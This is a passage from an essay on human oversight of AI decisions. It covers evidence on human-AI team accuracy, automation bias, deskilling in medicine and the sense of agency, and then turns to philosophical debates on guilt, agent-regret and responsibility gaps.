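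The people looking at birds raised accuracy from the AI's 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every hundred pictures. With the hotel reviews, people introduced four more errors per hundred answers than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, though they haven't tested this. That would also explain why the less accurate students in Douer and Meyer's factory did worse than their machine.

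The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance because few experiments tested creative tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Creative work may suit a partnership because one side can supply the idea and the other can fill in the routine parts. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Giving people the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference.

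These averages come from widely varying experiments on tasks the researchers chose. The pooled measures, such as accuracy, also may not reflect how much worse some errors are than others. Still, the result is evidence that adding a human check can make decisions worse. As AI systems improve, giving a person the final say reduces accuracy on more tasks.

Where the AI outperformed people, people with its help still did 0.74 better than people without it, so such users shouldn't necessarily work alone. If the law requires a person to decide, giving her a good machine is a large improvement, even though she won't make full use of it.

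### What doctors add, and what they lose

Medicine has better trials than most fields, but few of them test whether human oversight improves a machine's decisions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish breast-screening trial with nearly 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual two readings, and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 55% of patients when AI marked suspicious spots on the video, against 40% without it. These trials show that AI helps doctors, but because neither tested the AI alone, they can't show whether doctors improve on its decisions.

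A trial of written diagnosis compared physicians using GPT-4 with GPT-4 alone. Fifty physicians worked through complex cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access got almost no benefit from a model that scored far higher than they did.

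Sánchez offers an untested explanation. When software marks a spot on a screen, the doctor can check it quickly by looking at the spot. A diagnosis written in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning to check as to reach, so she can't readily tell when to accept it. If this is right, a person on watch is most useful where checking an output is much easier than producing it.

Another experiment in Sánchez's review measured what happens when the advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Since the system was right 70% of the time on those 40, it is possible to work out how each group would have compared with simply following it:

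| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| Anyone who always followed the advice | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The inexperienced radiologists spoiled a fifth of the right ratings and corrected a fifth of the wrong ones, so they were no better than chance at choosing which ratings to change. The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely to change a wrong rating as a right one, but their corrections barely made up for the right ratings they spoiled. If the system had been right 95% of the time and they had changed its ratings at the same rates, they would have lowered its accuracy to about 80%, though presumably they would have deferred more to a system that good.

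This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. But the experimenters had given the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than a real system would make. The tendency is also not limited to machines. In another experiment, the same bad advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

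A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for the cancers that the AI failed to mark was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The inspector's green light is similar, since it signals that there is nothing to look for. Even with the prompts, though, the readers caught some cancers that the AI would have missed by itself. Whether they were worth keeping depends on how many false alarms they added.

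### Does relying on a machine wear away the user's skill?

The best-known recent test of Bainbridge's warning about fading skills comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it for routine use and in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. As Sánchez notes, the fall might have had other causes, because the study had no comparison group and both periods were short. The mix of patients examined without AI could have changed, for instance if doctors began to use AI for patients they thought more likely to have adenomas.

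In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied thirteen Norwegian endoscopists who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
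|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. Individually, six doctors did worse in the last phase than in the first, five did better and two stayed about the same.

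The two studies are compatible. The margin of error in the Norwegian study still allows for a fall from 28% to about 23% among experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. The doctors' situations also differed, since the Polish doctors were working without AI in some procedures while using it in others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may wear off once doctors stop using AI.

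The Polish situation is the relevant one for someone who has to step in when a machine fails. She has been using the machine until it fails, so the chance that her skill will return in a few months doesn't help her when she has to step in. The Polish finding is weaker evidence than the Norwegian one in some respects, but if it is right, it applies to the person an organisation relies on as its safeguard.

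### Does it help to tell people that they are responsible?

If users were missing errors because they felt the decision was the machine's responsibility, reminding them of their own should make them check more. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested this with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants picked five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated all ten. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it didn't recognise an academic title.

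One group read that European data-protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain it afterwards. They reported feeling more responsible than people who read only basic instructions (3.5 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). But they didn't check significantly more, and they chose no better, with both groups picking between four and four and a half of the five suitable applicants on average.

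Another group read that such systems make errors. In the first task they opened an average of 15 pages of detail, compared with eight for the group given basic instructions. They also rated their own decisions more highly, but they too chose no better applicants. The task may have been too easy to reveal an improvement. Across all the groups, however, people who opened more pages of detail chose better applicants.

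Even the increase in felt responsibility is doubtful. It was measured by asking people whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the data-protection law, and only one group had just read about that law. Kupfer and colleagues also cite flight-simulator research that did find less automation bias when people were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. So responsibility may reduce automation bias when people are responsible for something specific that they can do better.

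Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, report a randomised experiment with real physicians. Each of the 96 physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam and then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise hers. The groups differed in how the instructions divided responsibility between the physician and the AI's developers:

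| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No statement about it | 59.2% |
| All with the physician | 59.6% |
| Shared equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders when the physician and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility had no measurable effect. Physicians who shared responsibility equally scored low, which might be chance, but they were also much worse at judging how likely they were to be right. The reminders added more than one correct diagnosis in ten, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 2.1.

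Physicians who saw the reminders revised their opinions more often than those who saw no statement, so the reminders didn't make them cling to their own opinions. The group with equal responsibility also revised more often but ended up much less accurate, so the number of revisions can't explain the result. Perhaps the reminders made physicians look again at the right moment and choose better when to give way. Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible anyone felt, so this explanation remains a guess, and the finding needs repeating because each group had only 24 physicians.

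The paper also gives no figure for the AI's accuracy on these cases. A model of that generation would probably have answered licensing-exam questions more accurately than any of the four groups did. If so, the reminders reduced the accuracy lost by letting physicians make the final decision, but this does not show that physicians should make it.

### Excusing the watcher or equipping her

The experiments support the view that nobody should blame a watcher for errors she was in no position to catch. They also offer a rough standard for judging a single miss. When the AI overlooked a cancer, specialists working with it usually missed it too, so one such miss is very weak evidence that a reader was careless. An investigator should compare her with other careful people using the same machine in the same conditions, since someone working without it may see things that she would not.

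But a watcher's inability to help often results from how someone arranged her work. Parasuraman and colleagues' volunteers watched well until they had to steer and manage fuel at the same time. The physicians who saw reminders started out no better at diagnosis than those who didn't. An employer who takes a watcher's failures as proof that people can't watch may be seeing the effects of his own staffing and software. If so, the watcher still has an excuse, but the employer has a reason to change her job.

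Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is too risky. She also thought machines should fail obviously instead of compensating for a fault until it is out of control. If a person has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even if another way would be more efficient. Bainbridge also saw that operators of the most successful machines may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job. An organisation that buys a reliable machine to save on skilled staff is therefore likely to cut training when its operators need it most.

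Researchers agree less about planting errors to keep people alert. Kupfer and colleagues suggest building deliberate mistakes into a system and pointing them out when users overlook them. Bainbridge thought it would be wrong to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which computer assistance made results worse because the operator still made every decision himself and also had to check the computer.

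In the factory, suppose that one green light in 1,000 is wrong, and the manager tests the inspector by slipping in ten more defective parts with false green lights for every 1,000 green-lit parts. A green-lit part is now about 11 times as likely to be defective, so a sensible inspector needs only about an eleventh as much evidence to reject one. She will catch more real defects but also scrap more good parts. The manager can limit this by planting very few defective parts, telling her how rare real errors are, and judging her on the good parts she scraps as well as the planted ones she finds.

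For some machines, no training will make a person discerning enough to improve on individual outputs, but she may still be useful in another role. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns doctors of sepsis, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Even attentive clinicians who saw one alert at a time were badly placed to notice this. Detecting these failures took thousands of records, which is a reason to give Kuflik's background oversight to people who have the data and the time to use it.

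An operator can't respond to faults that develop within seconds and without warning, as in some nuclear reactors. Bainbridge held that these faults require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

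## Do users feel less responsible with a better machine, and should they?

In the factory experiments, students with a better machine rated their own responsibility lower. Douer and Meyer later tested whether an onlooker would judge the user's responsibility differently. They paired people so that one, the actor, made decisions with the help of an automated system while the other, the observer, only watched. Each pair worked with two systems, one more capable than the other.

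Actors and observers gave similar assessments of how good the person and the system were, and of how responsibility was divided between the two. They disagreed about bad results. Actors tended to blame the system more than their own limitations. Observers didn't allow enough for the system's capabilities when judging the actor's responsibility.

When the inspector complains that the machine let her down, she may be right, but people in her position tend to think this whether or not it is true. Her manager, who thinks she should have caught the part, is likely to err the other way. Neither impression is good evidence of whether she was careless. Douer and Meyer suggest showing both of them performance figures and her calculated share of the responsibility, which might at least help them agree on how much she contributed.

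### Feeling responsible for an unavoidable crash

In the drone experiment, only the people left with a single action felt less responsible for the final crash. Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible as long as they have a meaningful choice. (Participants could also refuse every action on offer, but they did so in fewer than one decision in 50.)

Lack of choice may not be the whole explanation. In the first nine emergencies, the software always left the correct action available, so people who had one option and took it every time saw the software succeed nine times in a row and then fail. People with more options sometimes picked the wrong one and crashed, so they saw a worse record. Faas and colleagues didn't vary the software's reliability separately, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having less choice from the effect of seeing a better record.

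The one-option group didn't shift the responsibility to the software's developer, whom all four groups rated about the same. (The paper is inconsistent about the software itself. Its results report that the one-option and six-option groups rated it differently, while its abstract says that the ratings didn't change.)

The people who did feel responsible could not have prevented the crash either, but they didn't know that. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", and their results suggest this would work. An employer could add a useless second button to make a worker feel responsible for crashes she can't stop.

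### Feeling in control

Psychologists study a related experience called the sense of agency, in which people feel in control of their own actions and, through them, events in the world. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) distinguishes two parts. The feeling of agency is immediate, and people barely notice it. The judgement of agency comes later, when someone thinks about what happened and decides whether she caused it. Researchers measure the judgement by asking people directly. To measure the feeling, they often ask people to estimate the time between an action and its result, because people who cause something deliberately tend to perceive the interval as shorter than it was.

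In Didion and colleagues' experiments, people gave a computer an instruction, and the computer acted on it in a way that led to a further result. People felt agency over the computer's action but not over the result. Yet they judged that they had caused the result when it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific.

Earlier research found a similar pattern between people. When one person gave a signal and another acted on it, the first felt agency over the second person's action, but neither felt agency over the final outcome. The feeling can therefore be missing even when no machine is involved, and its absence isn't evidence of innocence. An officer who orders an unlawful shooting may not immediately feel that he has killed anyone, but he is still to blame.

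An inspector might click Accept without feeling that she had sent out a defective part, then conclude that evening that she had. The later judgement is more relevant after an accident, but other people can influence it. In another study that Didion and colleagues describe, people working with a computer had no measurable feeling of agency over an outcome, but judged that they had caused it when the experimenters told them they had.

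Research on automation and the sense of agency gives mixed results. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, had students inflate a balloon on a screen. Each pump earned them a little money, but they lost it all if the balloon burst. Students who pumped by hand averaged 17.0 pumps on the balloons that didn't burst, compared with 14.8 when the computer pumped and they only decided when to stop. A second experiment varied how much the computer decided about starting the inflation. The more it decided, the less in control students felt and the less risk they took.

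Reliability had a different effect in a third experiment, where students felt more in control when their decision aid was more reliable. But Chen and Zhang also cite an experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues (2023) in which operators felt more in control with a less reliable system, possibly because they had to think harder.

The conflict may arise partly because people feel in control when things go well. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022) describes research in which people steered a circle towards a goal. They felt more in control when a computer helped them steer, even though their own movements then had less effect.

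In Nakashima and Kumada's experiment, 24 volunteers pressed a key to brake a moving circle. In 90 of every 105 trials, the circle stopped by itself, whatever they did. The volunteers knew this happened in some trials but not which ones. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their control over these automatic stops at 5.8, not far below the 6.8 they gave the stops they caused. If the circle flashed when they pressed the key, their rating for automatic stops rose to 6.1, although the flash had nothing to do with the braking.

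A better machine could therefore make its user feel more in control of results she hardly influences. This is compatible with Douer and Meyer's finding that students with better machines gave lower ratings. Their questions were mostly about how much the students had relied on the machine, and someone can rely heavily on a machine while feeling that everything is under control.

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) asked people about guilt in a version of the dictator game, in which a player decides how to divide money with someone else. In their version, two players decided jointly, and the second was either a person or a machine. Having a machine as a partner had no detectable effect on how responsible or guilty people felt. This is some evidence that people don't automatically feel less guilty when they share a decision with a machine. But we can learn little from it about reliable machines, because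 a dictator game has no correct answer, so a machine can't be reliable at it.

None of these experiments involved serious harm. At worst, people lost points or a little money, or watched a simulated drone crash. The ratings are also ambiguous. Someone who rates her responsibility at 2 out of 7 might mean that she contributed little, that she had no real choice, that she did nothing wrong or that someone else should answer for the result. Any of these can be true without the others.

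### Guilt and agent-regret

Whether a user should feel responsible depends on which feeling is meant. Guilt is blame that a person directs at herself. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that on any of the main theories of blame, it never fits someone who isn't at fault. If blame is a negative moral judgement, there has to be a failing to judge. If it is a form of anger or resentment, it is misplaced when the person did nothing wrong. So an inspector who was justified in accepting a green-lit part has nothing to feel guilty about, however bad the injury was.

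Still, it would be strange if she felt only what she would feel reading about the accident in a newspaper. Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone can regret the child's death, but the driver regrets it as something he did, which Williams called agent-regret. In a passage quoted by Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, Williams wrote that there is "something special" about the driver's relation to what happened, which his lack of fault doesn't remove. Williams thought people would rightly try to console the driver, but would also have doubts about him if he got over it too easily.

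People act on the two feelings in different ways. Someone who feels guilty usually resolves to behave differently next time, which may be a mistake if she behaved well. Suppose the inspector feels so guilty that she stops trusting green lights and rejects every green-lit part that looks more defective than good to her. Of every 1,000 parts, the machine green-lights 52 defective ones and 522 good ones. She would now catch about 36 of those defective parts and scrap about 161 of the good ones.

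That is better than accepting every green-lit part if missing a defect is at least four and a half times as bad as scrapping a good part. This may well be true when a defect can maim someone, but then the stricter approach was already better before the accident. The factory knew how often the machine missed defects, so one injury is hardly a reason to change the rule, unless it shows that defects are more dangerous than anyone thought.

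Agent-regret doesn't require the user to think she should have acted differently. It gives her a reason to find out how the injured person is, explain what happened and help if she can.

### Driver, passenger or bystander?

Agent-regret fits only someone whose own action contributed to the harm. A bystander who sees a lorry hit a child may have nightmares for years, but he can't regret it as his own doing. A passenger in the lorry is somewhere in between. Which of them does a user who reasonably deferred to a machine resemble?

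The inspector who approves each part resembles the driver. Although he was driving the lorry himself and she only approved what the machine had already passed, drivers rely on machines too. Suppose the child died because the lorry's brakes failed a week after a mechanic had tested them. The driver was right to trust the brakes and did nothing to make them fail. He would still feel terrible about having hit a child, and nobody would tell him that the brakes' reliability made this feeling silly.

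It also doesn't help the inspector that her share in the factory's decisions is close to zero, because her regret is about the one part she accepted.

If a conveyor instead takes the green-lit parts straight to packing, and she has only a stop button, she is more like a passenger who could have shouted a warning. But she has more reason for agent-regret than an ordinary passenger, because stopping bad parts is her job and he has no duty to watch the road. A person overseeing a drone who has only one available action, and takes it without success, is close to being a bystander.

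People in self-driving cars are harder to classify. Jacinta, whose car hit a child on the way to the supermarket, started the car as a driver would but then sat in it like a passenger. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments, with 2,668 participants, comparing the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three had any control over the vehicle, which injured a pedestrian in the same way each time. Participants held the people in the driverless vehicles more responsible than the passenger in the ordinary taxi, whether they took the occupant's point of view or an onlooker's.

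This makes some sense for the owner, because she chose the car and decided to let it drive. It is harder to justify for the passenger in the driverless taxi, who, like the other taxi passenger, bought a ride from a company that supplied the driving. Perhaps people give her some of the responsibility that a human driver would have had, but she is still a passenger even when there is no driver to blame.

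Whether the user is more like a driver or a passenger affects what she should do next, but not whether she is to blame, since none of these people is at fault. Most people would expect the lorry driver to be willing to face the child's family. They might admire a passenger who did so, but a bystander who insisted on apologising would only confuse them.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

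Goetze thinks the lorry driver is one of many people who have reason to take responsibility for something that wasn't their fault. For example, if an angry child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, everyone expects the child's parents to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

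In Goetze's view, the parents are "morally entangled" with what the child does because no clear line separates their agency from the child's. The driver is entangled with his own past self, since he can always wonder whether he might have done something differently. Someone entangled with a harm has reason to feel bad about it and to take on some of the duties that a person at fault would have had, such as apologising, explaining and making amends.

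Goetze focuses mainly on the people who build autonomous systems, but includes those who use them, because how they deploy a system helps determine its inputs. This reasoning fits a doctor who decides which patients' scans to give to an AI model, but it fits the inspector less well, because the inspector chooses neither the machine nor the parts.

Goetze also holds that entanglement is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity. An inspector who takes pride in her work would then owe the injured person more than a colleague who sees it as just a job. This seems unfair to conscientious people. It would be better to base the duty on the role, which both inspectors share.

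Without relying on identity, Kiener supposes that nobody is responsible for some harm done by an AI system and asks whether a person involved could make herself responsible just by saying so. He argues that she can't make herself blameworthy this way. Champagne and Tonkens had proposed that military commanders agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever their autonomous weapons do. Kiener replies that people can blame a commander who is at fault without any such agreement, and that the agreement can't make it appropriate to blame one who isn't, just as declaring that you deserve hatred doesn't make you deserve it.

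But the inspector can make herself answerable. Kiener compares this to making a promise. Someone who promises to help a friend move house takes on a new duty, and she gives the friend control over it, because he can release her from it. In Kiener's view, a person who has suffered harm has a similar interest in somebody owing him an explanation, and in being able to decide when he has heard enough. Otherwise his injury is just bad luck, handled by an insurance company. If the inspector tells him that she accepted the part and will answer for it, he has someone to ask for an explanation.

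Kiener argues that a victim's need is not enough to create this duty without someone taking it on. However much a man would like his neighbour to paint his house, his wish doesn't oblige the neighbour to do it. Victims may need help badly enough that anyone who can easily give it should, but that doesn't mean one particular person owes them an answer.

Only people involved in developing or using the machine can take responsibility for what it did, since an apology from a stranger would mean little and might be insulting. Taking responsibility means most when it comes from someone who was close to the harm or made an important contribution to it. Users are usually closer to the harm than developers, though developers may have contributed more.

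Taking responsibility is normally voluntary, so Kiener accepts that some gaps may remain. He thinks it can become a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully take responsibility, because walking away would humiliate the victim. An organisation could also make it a condition of certain jobs, but this is risky because an inspector who has to explain every accident to the people it injured may soon become the person they blame.

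### The cost of feeling responsible

A user who blames herself for something she couldn't have prevented suffers needlessly, and the most conscientious users probably suffer most. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) thinks that most writers on responsibility gaps overlook this kind of harm because they assume that responsibility is a good thing. He points out that in practice people blame one another too quickly and ignore mitigating circumstances. With new machines, they may also scapegoat a user who had no say in the design.

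Danaher's main argument is about tragic choices, in which a person can meet one serious obligation only by failing another. A doctor can save a patient aged 50 or a patient aged 80, but not both. Whichever she saves, she may always feel that she failed the other. Danaher explains this with a comparison from Williams between beliefs and desires. A man who thinks he got married on a Friday, and then learns it was a Saturday, gives up the first belief. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and picks Aruba, he may go on wishing he had seen New York. Moral conflicts are like the second case, because the unmet obligation doesn't disappear.

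According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that the choice isn't tragic, handing it to someone else, or making it and living with the consequences. Handing it to another person only moves the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, spare users from traumatic material by looking at it themselves. Danaher assumes that present machines don't suffer over their decisions, so giving a tragic choice to a machine can remove some of the burden, but only if people accept the resulting responsibility gap and don't look for someone to fill it.

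Danaher applies this argument only to tragic choices, and only to machines that people are confident are reliable. Both conditions are hard to meet at once. The inspector's machine has a record that people can check, but passing a bad part is an error, not a tragic choice, so Danaher's argument doesn't excuse the inspector.

The doctor's choice is tragic, so there is no correct answer to test a machine against. At most, the hospital could confirm that the machine weighs age and the chance of survival as the hospital intended. In that case, the hospital has already made the tragic choice, as a general policy, before either patient arrives.

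Danaher discusses a similar objection. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists reported that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Later analysis showed that a risk score generally can't satisfy every standard of fairness at once. The designer of a program has to make the compromise explicit, while a judge can leave it vague, so using a program could make the burden heavier.

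Danaher accepts this as one possibility, but replies that designers can build machines that combine many considerations without showing how they weigh them. Such machines would relieve people only by hiding the trade-off from them. This comes close to pretending that the choice isn't tragic, which Danaher himself considers the least morally attractive strategy.

He has a better reply to the claim that people who hand over a decision remain just as responsible for the result. Two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field may be right to go to an arbitrator, and they aren't to blame for the division the arbitrator chooses. They are responsible for choosing a suitable arbitrator, just as hospital managers who let a machine divide a budget are responsible for choosing that machine.

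Organisations could call any awkward decision tragic and hand it to a machine to escape criticism. Danaher wants them to justify the handover openly and in advance, and suggests social insurance to compensate people for unexpected harm, though victims may want more than money. *Find the Gap* argues that responsibility requires people to be vulnerable to those they might harm, and that the organisations running autonomous systems already often shield their staff from this vulnerability. On that view, the doctor's discomfort is part of what makes her responsive to the patient she couldn't save. Danaher partly agrees, since he warns that people who hand over too many hard choices may lose the ability to make them.

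Goetze and Kiener can also reply that they aren't asking anyone to blame herself. The inspector can explain the accident, and even apologise for her part in it, while knowing that she did nothing wrong. This is true in principle, but people may find it hard to separate regret from guilt, especially when facing an angry victim. Her manager therefore has good reason to tell her plainly, and in front of others, that she wasn't at fault. Williams's driver needs people to tell him the same, and needing it isn't a defect in his character.

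### What should change as machines improve

A better machine makes guilt unfitting in more cases, because a careful user will more often be right to accept its output. It also gives users fewer occasions for agent-regret, but agent-regret is just as fitting when harm does occur. The inspector regrets that she accepted this part and that it injured someone, and both facts remain true however rarely the machine makes mistakes.

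She may also be right to feel that she contributes little, as long as she doesn't feel less bound by her duties. She should still feel that it is her job to reject a cracked part.

Not feeling guilty after an accident is only weak evidence that she did nothing wrong, given how readily Douer and Meyer's actors blamed the system. She should first ask whether anything about the part, or about the machine that week, ought to have made her check more closely. If not, she has no reason to feel guilty, though she may still want to write to the person who was injured.

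## If the user is not responsible, is anyone?

The inspector may have nothing to feel guilty about, but the defective part still injured someone. If the manager, the engineer and the people who tested the machine all acted well too, nobody is to blame. The best-known arguments for that conclusion, however, concern machines that nobody can predict or control.

### Unpredictable machines and reliable ones

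Matthias argued roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes knowing how it will behave.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. So neither of them is responsible for its errors.
4. Society won't give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.
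5. So there will be more and more harm for which nobody is responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run. But a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors while it learns, and the maker can't say who will suffer from them.

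Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns can make choices they neither encouraged nor foresaw. The officer who sent it out didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer, and if its suffering mattered as much as a person's, sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. Sparrow thought a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

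In Sparrow's view, the officer is not responsible for what the machine does because the machine chooses its own actions. Unpredictability alone would not remove the officer's responsibility, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will sometimes land in the wrong place. Sparrow compared the machine to a child soldier. Sending a child to kill a particular enemy might be more reliable than dropping a bomb from a great height, but the child could still do something else, and is too young to be responsible for it.

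The argument about reliable machines applies even if the machine doesn't learn or make choices. The factory knows that about one in eleven green-lit parts is defective, so it can roughly predict how many defective parts the machine will pass in a year. People escape blame because relying on the machine was reasonable given those figures, not because they lacked control over it, as in Matthias's and Sparrow's cases.

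Unpredictability is a poor defence for someone who knew about it and released the machine anyway. Simpson and Müller (2016) make this point in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, using Sparrow's own example of children who kill. They accept that nobody may be fully responsible if the children's parents could not have foreseen the killing. But a commander who arms children is plainly responsible for the people they kill, because it is negligent to give weapons to someone who lacks the competence to use them. A manager who can show that her machine makes a tenth of the errors people made has a much better defence, so the gap that comes from reliability is harder to close than the more famous gap that comes from unpredictability.

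Matthias considered statistics but dismissed them in a footnote. He wrote that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't determine who is responsible. He is right that the figure gives nobody control over the lift that stranded the executive. But somebody looked at the other 3% and decided the lifts were good enough to install, and that decision was under human control.

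(*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a gap is itself defective, and would split it into two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.)

### Is there a gap, and would it matter?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology opens a responsibility gap. In his view, holding one another responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine.

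In some apparent responsibility gaps, someone is in fact responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a man who treads in chewing gum. Somebody is to blame for dropping it, but he will never find out who. The paper also distinguishes gaps from the problem of many hands. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, several people were responsible, and it was difficult to work out how much responsibility each of them bore.

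But somebody did wrong in those cases. A flexible practice of holding people responsible can also let us blame someone when nobody did wrong, and Matthias objected that this would be unjust.

Another philosopher, Peter Königs, asks what would be so bad about a gap. Kiener helps frame this question in *AI and Responsibility* by saying that a gap requires both that nobody is responsible and that somebody needs to be. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this isn't a gap, because nobody needs to be.

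Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies to Königs that autonomous robots make decisions as adults do but can't feel the consequences. He thinks most people would regard this as the worst of both worlds. The danger is real, because a decision-maker that never suffers from bad decisions has no reason of its own to make better ones. But a robot doesn't need to feel anything if its owner pays for every accident, since the owner then has a reason to prevent them. Whether a gap in blame is bad therefore depends on how accidents are otherwise dealt with. If the injured person gets an explanation and enough money, and someone has a strong reason to prevent the next accident, it is hard to say what blaming a blameless person would add.

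### The people who decided to delegate

As with Jacinta's self-driving car, Porter looks for responsibility in the decision to hand a task to a machine. In another example, David manages an excellent care home where robots help residents out of their chairs. Physical therapists and specialists in ageing helped develop the robots. A resident called Tom expresses his wishes in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

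Porter distinguishes three levels in a decision to delegate. Someone puts the system to work, as David did. Regulators approve systems of that kind or set standards for them. Developers decide the limits the system will work within. She argues that the harm is attributable to all these people as if they had done it themselves.

Starting something isn't enough to make a person responsible for what follows. The organiser of a cricket match, for example, isn't responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. But when people delegate a task to a system, it also takes a person's place with the authority of those who delegated, so what it does counts as done in their name.

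The objection is that attributing Tom's injury to these people doesn't show that any of them did wrong. Suppose they all took care and the robots prevent many other injuries to residents and staff. We can then judge these people, but we would conclude that they behaved well, so there is still no culprit.

The phrase "as if they had done it themselves" also seems too strong. If David had pulled Tom up with his own hands, Tom's family would want to know whether he had been rough. Since he used robots, they should ask whether he chose suitable ones and noticed any earlier trouble with them. Porter's account is most useful for identifying whom to ask such questions, which in the factory case is the manager.

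### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks that harm from AI usually leaves too many responsible people, and that the difficulty is what to do with them all. By responsibility, he means answerability. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, illustrates the limits of answerability with another of Kiener's examples. Someone opens a door and smashes a vase standing behind it. She caused the damage, but nobody has a duty to guard against hidden vases, so Kiener thinks she owes no explanation.

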